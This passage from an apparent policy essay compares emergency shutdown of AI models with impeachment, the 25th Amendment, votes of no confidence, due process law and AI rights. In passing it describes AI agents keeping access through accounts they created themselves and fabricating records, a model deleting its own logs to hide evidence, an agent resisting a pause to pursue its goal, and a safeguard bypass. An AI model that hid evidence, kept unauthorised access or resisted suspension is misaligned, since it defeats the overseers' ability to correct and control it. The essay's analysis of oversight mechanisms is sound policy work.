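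A suspension has to require less evidence than a removal, or it will come too late, but the lower standard makes mistakes more likely. South Korea's parliament has suspended three presidents and one acting president since 2004, and the court gave two of the four their powers back. Roh Moo-hyun was reinstated after 63 days. The Assembly impeached Han, the acting president, less than two weeks after he took over from Yoon. The court reinstated him 87 days later, with only one of eight judges voting to uphold the impeachment, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025).

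Yoon's case took the court 111 days. A model could lose much of its commercial value in that time, because developers release new ones every few months. The ruling on a suspended model therefore has to come within weeks, and the deadline has to be binding. South Korean law gives the court 180 days, but Hong notes that lawyers generally regard this limit as advisory.

Yoon lost his legal powers when he was suspended, but he kept his bodyguards. They kept investigators out of his compound on 3 January, and it took a massive operation to detain him on 15 January. An AI agent can likewise have passwords that still work after its owner has withdrawn its authority, or use accounts it has created itself, as OpenAI's agents did. An order suspending a model should therefore cover every account the model has used or created.

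Somebody must also take charge while the case is pending. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, objects that South Korea gives this job to the prime minister, whom the president appointed. During Yoon's suspension, the acting president vetoed bills to appoint special prosecutors in cases involving Yoon and his wife. Prime Minister Han refused to fill three vacancies on the Constitutional Court, which left only six judges, so a single dissent would have saved Yoon. Han's replacement, the finance minister Choi Sang-mok, filled two of the seats.

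The developer of a suspended model has a similar advantage, because it still holds the logs and the weights and employs the people who understand them. It should have no say in who judges the case, and outside evaluators should copy the logs on the first day.

Kwak would also change the court's voting rule so that a president's removal stands unless six judges reject it. At present, removal takes six votes, so three judges out of eight can overrule two thirds of parliament. Under Kwak's rule, the nine-member panel from the discussion of impeachment would keep a suspended model off unless six members voted to restore it. The panel would restore a dangerous model only 2.5 per cent of the time, but it would keep a safe one off 27 per cent of the time. That might be acceptable if the suspected danger were extreme, but it would be too harsh as a general rule, since a suspension may rest on very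 little evidence.

### Nine officials and a letter

On paper, the United States can suspend a president even faster. Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, which the states ratified in 1967, covers a president who is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office" and can't or won't step aside. The vice president and at least eight of the 15 heads of executive departments must sign a declaration and send it to the leaders of both chambers of Congress. The vice president becomes acting president as soon as they send it, according to Just Security's *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today*. The president can then fight back:

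1. The president declares in writing that no inability exists.
2. The vice president and the department heads have four days to repeat their declaration, and the vice president stays in charge in the meantime. If they don't repeat it, the president resumes power.
3. If they do, Congress decides the matter within 21 days. If it is not in session, it must first assemble within 48 hours.
4. The vice president stays in charge only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. If either vote falls short, or Congress doesn't vote in time, the president resumes power.

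The dispute can last at most 27 days from the president's challenge. The president keeps the office throughout and can challenge the decision any number of times, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024) points out. Section 4 also needs more votes than impeachment, which needs only a simple majority in the House.

Nobody has ever used Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. The amendment's main author, Senator Birch Bayh, gave the example of a president who is unconscious for 30 minutes while missiles are on their way, and Section 4 would probably work well in that case. It is much less likely to work against a president who is awake and objects, because the people who must act first are mostly the president's appointees. Senator Robert Kennedy raised this problem when Congress was debating the amendment. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke, the Secretary of State called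 cabinet meetings to keep the government running, and Wilson fired him for it.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*, by John Feerick, who helped draft the amendment, explains why the drafters chose these officials anyway. They see the president up close, and the public is more likely to believe allies than opponents. Their involvement also makes a frivolous attempt unlikely. But the vice president can block the procedure by refusing to take part. On 12 January 2021, six days after the attack on the Capitol, the House asked Vice President Mike Pence to act against Donald Trump, and he refused.

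Congress can give the department heads' role to another body. Representative Jamie Raskin twice proposed one made up of doctors and former senior officials, but neither bill reached a vote of the full House. A president could veto such a bill, and the vice president would still have to agree to any transfer of power.

Staff at an AI company are in much the same position as the cabinet. They see the system at close range but depend on the company for their jobs. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could serve as the other body if they had the power to suspend a model. Two evaluators from different organisations might sign a declaration that a model was no longer under reliable control. The developer would have to halt the model at once but could object, and a panel would then decide by a fixed date. The company must not be able to end the evaluators' access in the meantime,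 the way Wilson forced out his Secretary of State.

The default in Section 4 of the 25th Amendment would be risky for AI. If Congress does nothing for 21 days, the president returns to power. That protects the voters' choice, but under the same rule a developer could get its suspended model back by handing over its records slowly. The panel should therefore be able to extend the suspension if the developer has delayed handing over evidence.

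Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as losing control of a model. Just Security describes three readings of "unable": a medical diagnosis, an inference from the president's conduct, or whatever the nine officials decide. It favours the second, based on a pattern of conduct and advice from medical experts. Judging by conduct also suits AI, because nobody can yet reliably diagnose a model's aims by inspecting its weights. The third reading would let evaluators suspend a model because they disliked the company.

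### Removal without an accusation

In a vote of no confidence, a parliament can remove a government just because a majority no longer wants it, without having to prove wrongdoing or inability. The British House of Commons brought down James Callaghan's government this way in March 1979, by 311 votes to 310, and a general election followed.

Cato Unbound's *Our Overprotected Chief Executive* discusses attempts to bring the vote of no confidence to the United States. The legal scholar Sanford Levinson would let the House and Senate, voting together, end a president's term by a two-thirds majority. After Watergate, Representative Henry Reuss proposed a threshold of 60 per cent in each chamber, followed within 90 to 110 days by new elections for president, vice president and the whole of Congress. Few members would vote for a motion that put their own seats at risk, but that risk would at least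 discourage them from removing a president over a minor quarrel.

Customers can already treat an AI model this way. If the furniture maker stops trusting its purchasing agent, it can drop the agent without proving a fault, though it must then find another way to buy hinges. A government can do the same with the models it uses itself, but losing trust in a model gives it much less right to withdraw that model from everyone else. Parliament can dismiss a prime minister because the prime minister's authority comes from parliament, but a developer's other customers never asked the government to choose their model. If a government could withdraw any model without proving a fault, it could also use that power to punish a developer.

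A narrow version is still worth having for cases where a model has fabricated records, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Evaluators may then be unable to prove that the model did harm, and requiring proof would reward the fabrication. They should be able to keep the model suspended until the developer produces records they can trust.

Germany restricts votes of no confidence in another way. Under Article 67 of its constitution, parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor, with at least 48 hours between the motion and the vote. In the Weimar Republic of the 1920s and early 1930s, parties that agreed on nothing else could combine to bring down a government, leaving nobody able to form the next one. Parliament has held only two votes under the newer rule. The first, against Willy Brandt in 1972, fell two votes short, and the second replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl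 in 1982.

The AI equivalent is to have a fallback ready before withdrawing a model. A hospital could run a second triage system on a sample of its patients each week, so that the staff know it works. For a widely used model, having each customer name a substitute isn't enough, because if thousands of companies all chose the same rival model, its provider might not have the computing capacity to take them all at once.

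But the German rule would be dangerous as a condition for an emergency stop. A chancellor who has lost parliament's support can usually stay on for a few weeks without disaster, whereas an agent breaking into hospital networks can't be left running while people look for a replacement. The law should require customers that run critical services to prepare a fallback in advance, and let the authorities stop the model even if those customers haven't prepared one.

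### Orders that expire

Yoon tried to exploit a weakness in South Korea's check on martial law. His order would have stood if the soldiers had kept enough lawmakers out of the chamber. In July 2025 parliament barred troops and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's approval (International IDEA, *Republic of Korea*, 2025). Six parties then proposed a constitutional amendment under which martial law would end after 48 hours unless parliament approved it, so a president could not have prolonged it by blocking a vote (Kim and Shim, 2026). Yoon's party boycotted the vote on the amendment in May 2026, leaving 178 members present when the proposal needed 191 (Son, *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea*, 2026).

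In 1973 Congress put a time limit on the president's emergency use of military force by passing the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress authorises it or extends the deadline. Up to 30 more days are allowed if the forces need them to withdraw safely.

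Presidents have continued military operations past the 60-day limit. Barack Obama reported air strikes on Libya to Congress on 21 March 2011, so the 60 days ran out on 20 May, but American forces took part until October. The administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because it involved no ground troops and little risk of American casualties. The bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days. Members of Congress sued, but the courts dismissed the case because they had no right to bring it.

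Expiry has worked badly here partly because the president both commands the forces and interprets the limit. Expiry would be easier to enforce for an order to shut down an AI model, because the developer would run the model and could switch it back on as soon as the government's order lapsed. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date.

Officials might still evade the limit by issuing a second order on the day the first expired. American presidents do something similar with national emergencies, which lapse after a year unless renewed. For more than 45 years, presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A law on AI shutdowns could require a judge to approve any extension and forbid a new order based on the same evidence.

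An expiry date can also bring a model back too soon. If the June directive against Anthropic had lapsed after seven days, Fable 5 could have returned on 19 June, before the company had finished the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. That would have done little harm if Anthropic was right about the risk, but if the government was right, a dangerous model would have been back on sale because officials had missed a deadline. Seven days may be enough for a judge to decide whether the evidence justifies a few more weeks, but probably not to settle whether the model is safe.

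### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A removal can fail even when it follows every rule. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this without proving misconduct. They gave no detailed reasons, even to the staff.

The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the company had been arranging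 for them to sell shares at a high price. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

A law firm later reviewed the affair for OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the dismissal was valid, but the board could not make it last. Votes of no confidence usually have no formal authority, yet they sometimes remove a leader more effectively. *How Leaders Come and Go* describes three such votes against deans of Michigan State University's law school, all of whom stepped down.

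The board would have been in a stronger position if it had explained itself and, as in Germany, chosen a successor before the vote. But the staff's refusal to work without Altman might still have defeated it. In Seoul, by contrast, a commander's refusal to drag lawmakers out of the chamber helped parliament stop the president.

An authority that withdraws a widely used AI model should expect the same kind of pressure OpenAI's board faced. Hospitals and manufacturers that can't work without the model would demand it back, however strong the evidence against it, and investors would support them. Another company might offer to run a copy, much as Microsoft offered to employ Altman.

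## What is owed to those affected by a shutdown

Impeachment gives an accused official a hearing before removal from office. An AI shutdown affects several parties at once. The developer loses income, its customers lose a service, and some legal scholars argue that a future AI system could itself have something to lose. Customers that demand a halted model back, such as hospitals and manufacturers, have usually done nothing wrong, and the developer may not have either.

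### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's or company's property without "due process of law", which normally means notice and a chance to reply. Officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. An early authority is the Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908).

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry for destruction, saying the meat had gone bad. The company refused, insisting the meat was sound. The inspectors then stopped the company's whole business, though it was storing about $2 million of goods, and threatened to arrest anyone who moved anything in or out. The company argued there was plenty of time for a hearing, since the poultry would keep for three months.

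The court ruled for the city. Officials may destroy unfit food at once, but the owner can sue them afterwards, and the officials must then prove to a jury that the food was unfit. Waiting for a hearing would have meant paying to guard the poultry, perhaps for a long time, with no certainty that the guard would work. The court called the stoppage of the rest of the business "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although it did not have to rule on this because the company's lawyer had not pressed the point.

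A halted AI model is easier to guard than a warehouse of poultry, because its weights can stay in secure storage while the two sides argue. The decision therefore supports halting a model before a hearing, but gives much weaker support for deleting it. The company's lawyer also objected that destroying the poultry would destroy the only proof of its condition, and deleting a model's weights would do the same. The remark about the warehouse also suggests that evidence against one model does not justify stopping everything its developer sells.

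The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits stopped. He had received the agency's reasons and a chance to answer in writing, but he could get a full hearing only after the payments ended. The court held that this was enough, after weighing three factors:

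- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge would receive all the missed payments if he won, so after a mistake he would only be without the money while he waited. That could still be a serious hardship, since a final decision took more than a year. But in 1970 the court had required a hearing before people's welfare was cut off, because a wrongful cut could take away "the very means by which to live" during the wait.

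The closest precedent for suspending an AI model is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury had indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements, and the corporation, which insures bank deposits, suspended him without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting it and a decision within another 60 days. An acquittal would have ended the suspension. The court unanimously upheld the procedure, reasoning that depositors needed quick protection and that the indictment was good evidence from an independent body that the suspension was not baseless.

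Congress had added the later hearing only in 1978, after a lower court found that the original law violated due process by providing no hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court has since made a similar distinction for public employees. The government must give those who can be dismissed only for good cause a limited hearing before firing them, but it can suspend them without pay before holding one.

### An order against a model that hospitals use

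Suppose 300 hospitals use the same model to rank emergency patients. Government evaluators find signs that it has been deleting entries from its own logs, and at noon on Monday an agency orders the developer to halt it everywhere. The three factors compare with the two earlier cases as follows:

| Factor | Eldridge's benefits | The bank president's job | The hospital model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Income during the wait, repaid if he won | His work, and a reputation that the indictment had already damaged | The developer's sales, with no automatic repayment |
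| Risk of a mistake | Limited by medical reports that he could answer | Limited by the grand jury's finding | Unknown, because it depends on one team's reading of the logs |
| Government's interest | Avoiding the cost of hearings and undeserved payments | Protecting depositors and confidence in the bank | Stopping a system that may be hiding harmful actions |

The government's interest strongly favors halting the model before holding a hearing. A prior hearing would require notifying the developer, and a model that can read its developer's messages might use the time to delete more evidence. The developer can usually survive a few days without the income, but a start-up with only one product might not. It would have the best argument for an exception like the one for people on welfare, who get a hearing before their benefits are cut off.

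The agency's weak point is that it may be mistaken, since nobody independent has checked its evidence. A second team of evaluators could do for this order what the grand jury did in the bank case. Suppose 20 per cent of such findings are wrong. If the second team confirms every correct finding and one in five of the wrong ones, fewer than 5 per cent of the confirmed findings will be wrong. The benefit would be smaller if both teams relied on the same altered logs. The second team could work while the model is off, and the order could lapse at noon on Tuesday if the team had not confirmed the finding by then.

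The developer should then get a hearing within days, because the ninety days allowed for a bank officer would be too long for a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would be fast enough, but it leaves the decision to the official who gave the order.

The developer also needs to know what it must respond to. Perez proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, the conditions for resumption, and who may certify that the developer has met those conditions. In June 2026 the government cited a way around Fable 5's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, so Anthropic could argue that the bypass was minor but had no such finding to rebut.

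### What the hospitals need

Back payment could make up for the developer's lost sales, but not for a heart attack that a hospital noticed too late. Patients have the most to lose from the order, but they are not parties to it. A hearing for each of the 300 hospitals would be unworkable, let alone one for every patient. But the hospitals know things that the agency and the developer don't, such as how well the model has been ranking patients and how long their staff can manage without it. The panel at the developer's hearing should therefore accept written evidence from the hospitals. It should not rely on the developer to describe the hospitals' needs, because the developer wants its model back and has a reason to exaggerate them.

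Hospitals affected by a shutdown need a way to keep working more than they need a hearing. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to sustain essential services when an AI system stops. Regulators would set the minimum for each sector, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. The authority that orders shutdowns would also need a plan for working without the systems it might have to stop.

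Existing law falls short of this. American rules and guidance on health data, the electricity grid and banking cover emergencies and recovery, but Perez found that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU's AI Act lists backup plans only as one possible way to make a high-risk system robust. California's vetoed SB 1047 would instead have required a developer to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

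The obvious objection is that hospitals adopt AI partly to save on labour, and paying staff to stand by in case it fails cancels some of the saving. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in Eldridge's case when it said that the cost of extra hearings may "come out of the pockets of the deserving". A hospital that pays for spare triage nurses may have less to spend on treatment.

A minimum level of service answers much of this objection. Suppose a hospital needed ten triage nurses on a busy shift before it had the model, and now needs four. If the rules require half the old capacity, it must have five people who can rank patients by hand, so it could train one nurse from another ward instead of keeping six more on the shift. It would also have to pay for practice, since nurses who never rank patients by hand will get worse at it. These costs would be harder to justify for a service that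 can safely stop for a week, which is a good reason to set the rules by sector.

Hospitals also need their records. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and regularly test whether they can restore them. Individuals would have a right to keep usable copies of their medical and financial records in a "vault" that no AI agent could reach. If the triage model had altered patients' files before the shutdown, doctors could compare them with the offline copies.

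A developer can give advance notice when it retires a model in the ordinary way. Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026 require companies that run humanlike chatbots to tell users before a service ends. In an emergency, the hospitals may have to learn of the halt as it happens, through a contact on duty at night. The message should list which earlier results they can no longer trust. If the model may have been hiding errors since Friday, someone has to recheck the patients it ranked over the weekend, which may be more urgent than finding a replacement.

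### Who pays for a mistaken shutdown

Suppose the hearing shows that the evaluators misread the logs and the model had deleted nothing. The model has been off for five days. The developer has lost $2 million a day in sales, and each hospital has spent $10,000 a day on extra staff. The developer's loss is $10 million, and the hospitals' combined loss is $15 million.

The poultry decision let the owner recover damages from the officials who had acted. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a Massachusetts case about a horse that a board of health had ordered killed because it supposedly had glanders, an infectious disease. The Massachusetts judges said a legislature could allow the killing without a hearing but could not make the owner bear the loss without one. The legislature could pay owners whose animals turned out to be healthy, or leave the officials liable if they were wrong.

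Personal liability would work badly for AI. An inspector might risk having to pay for a horse, but few officials would order a shutdown if a mistake could cost them $25 million. But if nobody compensated the developer or the hospitals, a shutdown would be too cheap for the government, which could then order one on thin evidence.

It would be better for the government to pay for mistakes out of public funds. Alex Sobel's proposed British clause would have done some of this by letting a court award compensation to a data centre that officials had shut down directly. But a rule that compensates only the company that received the order would leave out the hospitals, which lose more in this example. A law could require the government to reimburse them for the cost of providing the minimum service, whoever was at fault, and then recover the money from the developer if the model really had been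 deleting its logs. Hospitals that had prepared no fallback should get nothing, because reimbursing them would reward them for not preparing.

The law would also have to define a mistake. An agency can act reasonably on evidence that later proves misleading, and if it had to pay every time, it might wait too long for certainty. Paying only for unreasonable orders would keep the agency willing to act, but would leave innocent developers and hospitals to bear the cost of everyone else's safety. The case for compensating them is strongest when the order was reasonable but wrong, because they lost money for the public's benefit.

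### Would rights for AI outlaw the off-switch?

Several prominent figures oppose legal rights for AI because such rights could make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law could recognise some future AI systems as persons and still require every one to have an off-switch.

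Alexander and Simon's argument concerns natural persons, the legal category for humans. If an AI system were a person only in the sense that a corporation is, there would be no difficulty, because a state can dissolve a corporation. But a natural person has rights that the state must recognise and cannot simply cancel. They think an AI system's rights would include a right to continued existence, which would protect it against permanent deletion.

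In their view, a pause that preserves the system's weights and current state would leave that right intact. It would restrict the system's liberty, as quarantine and compulsory psychiatric care restrict a human's. Courts allow such restrictions if they protect other people, go no further than necessary and follow a fair procedure. Since a pause is usually enough to protect the public, the same reasoning would generally rule out deletion.

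The proposed procedure is close to the one for the bank president. A trusted AI without rights would watch the system for signs of danger and suspend it at once if any appeared. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. The suspended system couldn't attend, so an agent it had chosen in advance, either a human or another AI, would speak for it. Officials would have to justify the suspension again at regular intervals, because an endless suspension is equivalent to deletion.

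This addresses the fear about the first hours of an emergency, because nobody would have to win an argument about rights before switching the system off. It is less convincing for the later reviews. If officials must keep proving that a system is dangerous, one that has hidden the evidence may be switched back on, unless the board can count missing or fabricated records against it.

Alexander and Simon also expect that a legal guarantee of survival would make a capable system more willing to accept a pause, and they cite the off-switch game in support. But the robot in the original game has no interests of its own and defers only because it is unsure what the human wants. The guarantee might reassure a system that cares about its own existence, but it would not make an AI purchasing agent more willing to pause if its goal is to keep hinges in stock until Christmas, because a pause from November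 to January would defeat that goal even if its weights were preserved.

A more basic objection to AI rights is that present systems have no interests to weigh. If a model feels nothing and nothing can go well or badly for it, then halting it takes nothing from it, and only the humans need a hearing. Alexander and Simon largely agree about today's systems, and judge that current language models do not qualify as persons. Their possible criteria for personhood include reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity, consciousness or the capacity for feelings, and the ability to make and keep promises.

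Giving an AI model rights would be difficult, if only because it is unclear whether the weights, a copy or a character would hold them. One model can run as a huge number of separate copies, each of which may take on a different character. Researchers also disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Some think the right kind of computation would be enough, and others think consciousness requires a living brain. Today's law on shutdown doesn't have to settle these questions, and an agency that halts the hospitals' triage model can reasonably disregard the model's own interests.

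### Keeping the weights

Even if a model has no interests, its weights are worth keeping for a restart and as evidence. If some later model does have interests, it will matter much more whether it is paused or deleted. Alexander and Simon compare a suspended system to a person in dreamless sleep, except that the system doesn't age, and they say it loses no future opportunities. That seems too optimistic for a long suspension, since after ten years the system's work and the people it worked with may be gone.

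The main argument for deletion is that somebody could steal a dangerous model's stored weights and run them. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights offline and requiring several people to approve any access. Deletion before a hearing would be defensible only if nobody could secure the copies in time.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare, to preserving the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Alexander and Simon cite this as proof that preservation is affordable. However, the promise is voluntary, and the company could withdraw it, as it withdrew its commitment to pause training. The promise also need not outlast the company.

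The promise also covers less than they argue for, because they would preserve a system's state as well as its weights. Anthropic would keep the weights if it retired the model behind the furniture maker's purchasing agent. But the agent's notes on suppliers and unfinished orders are on the furniture maker's rented server, and would survive only if the furniture maker saved them.
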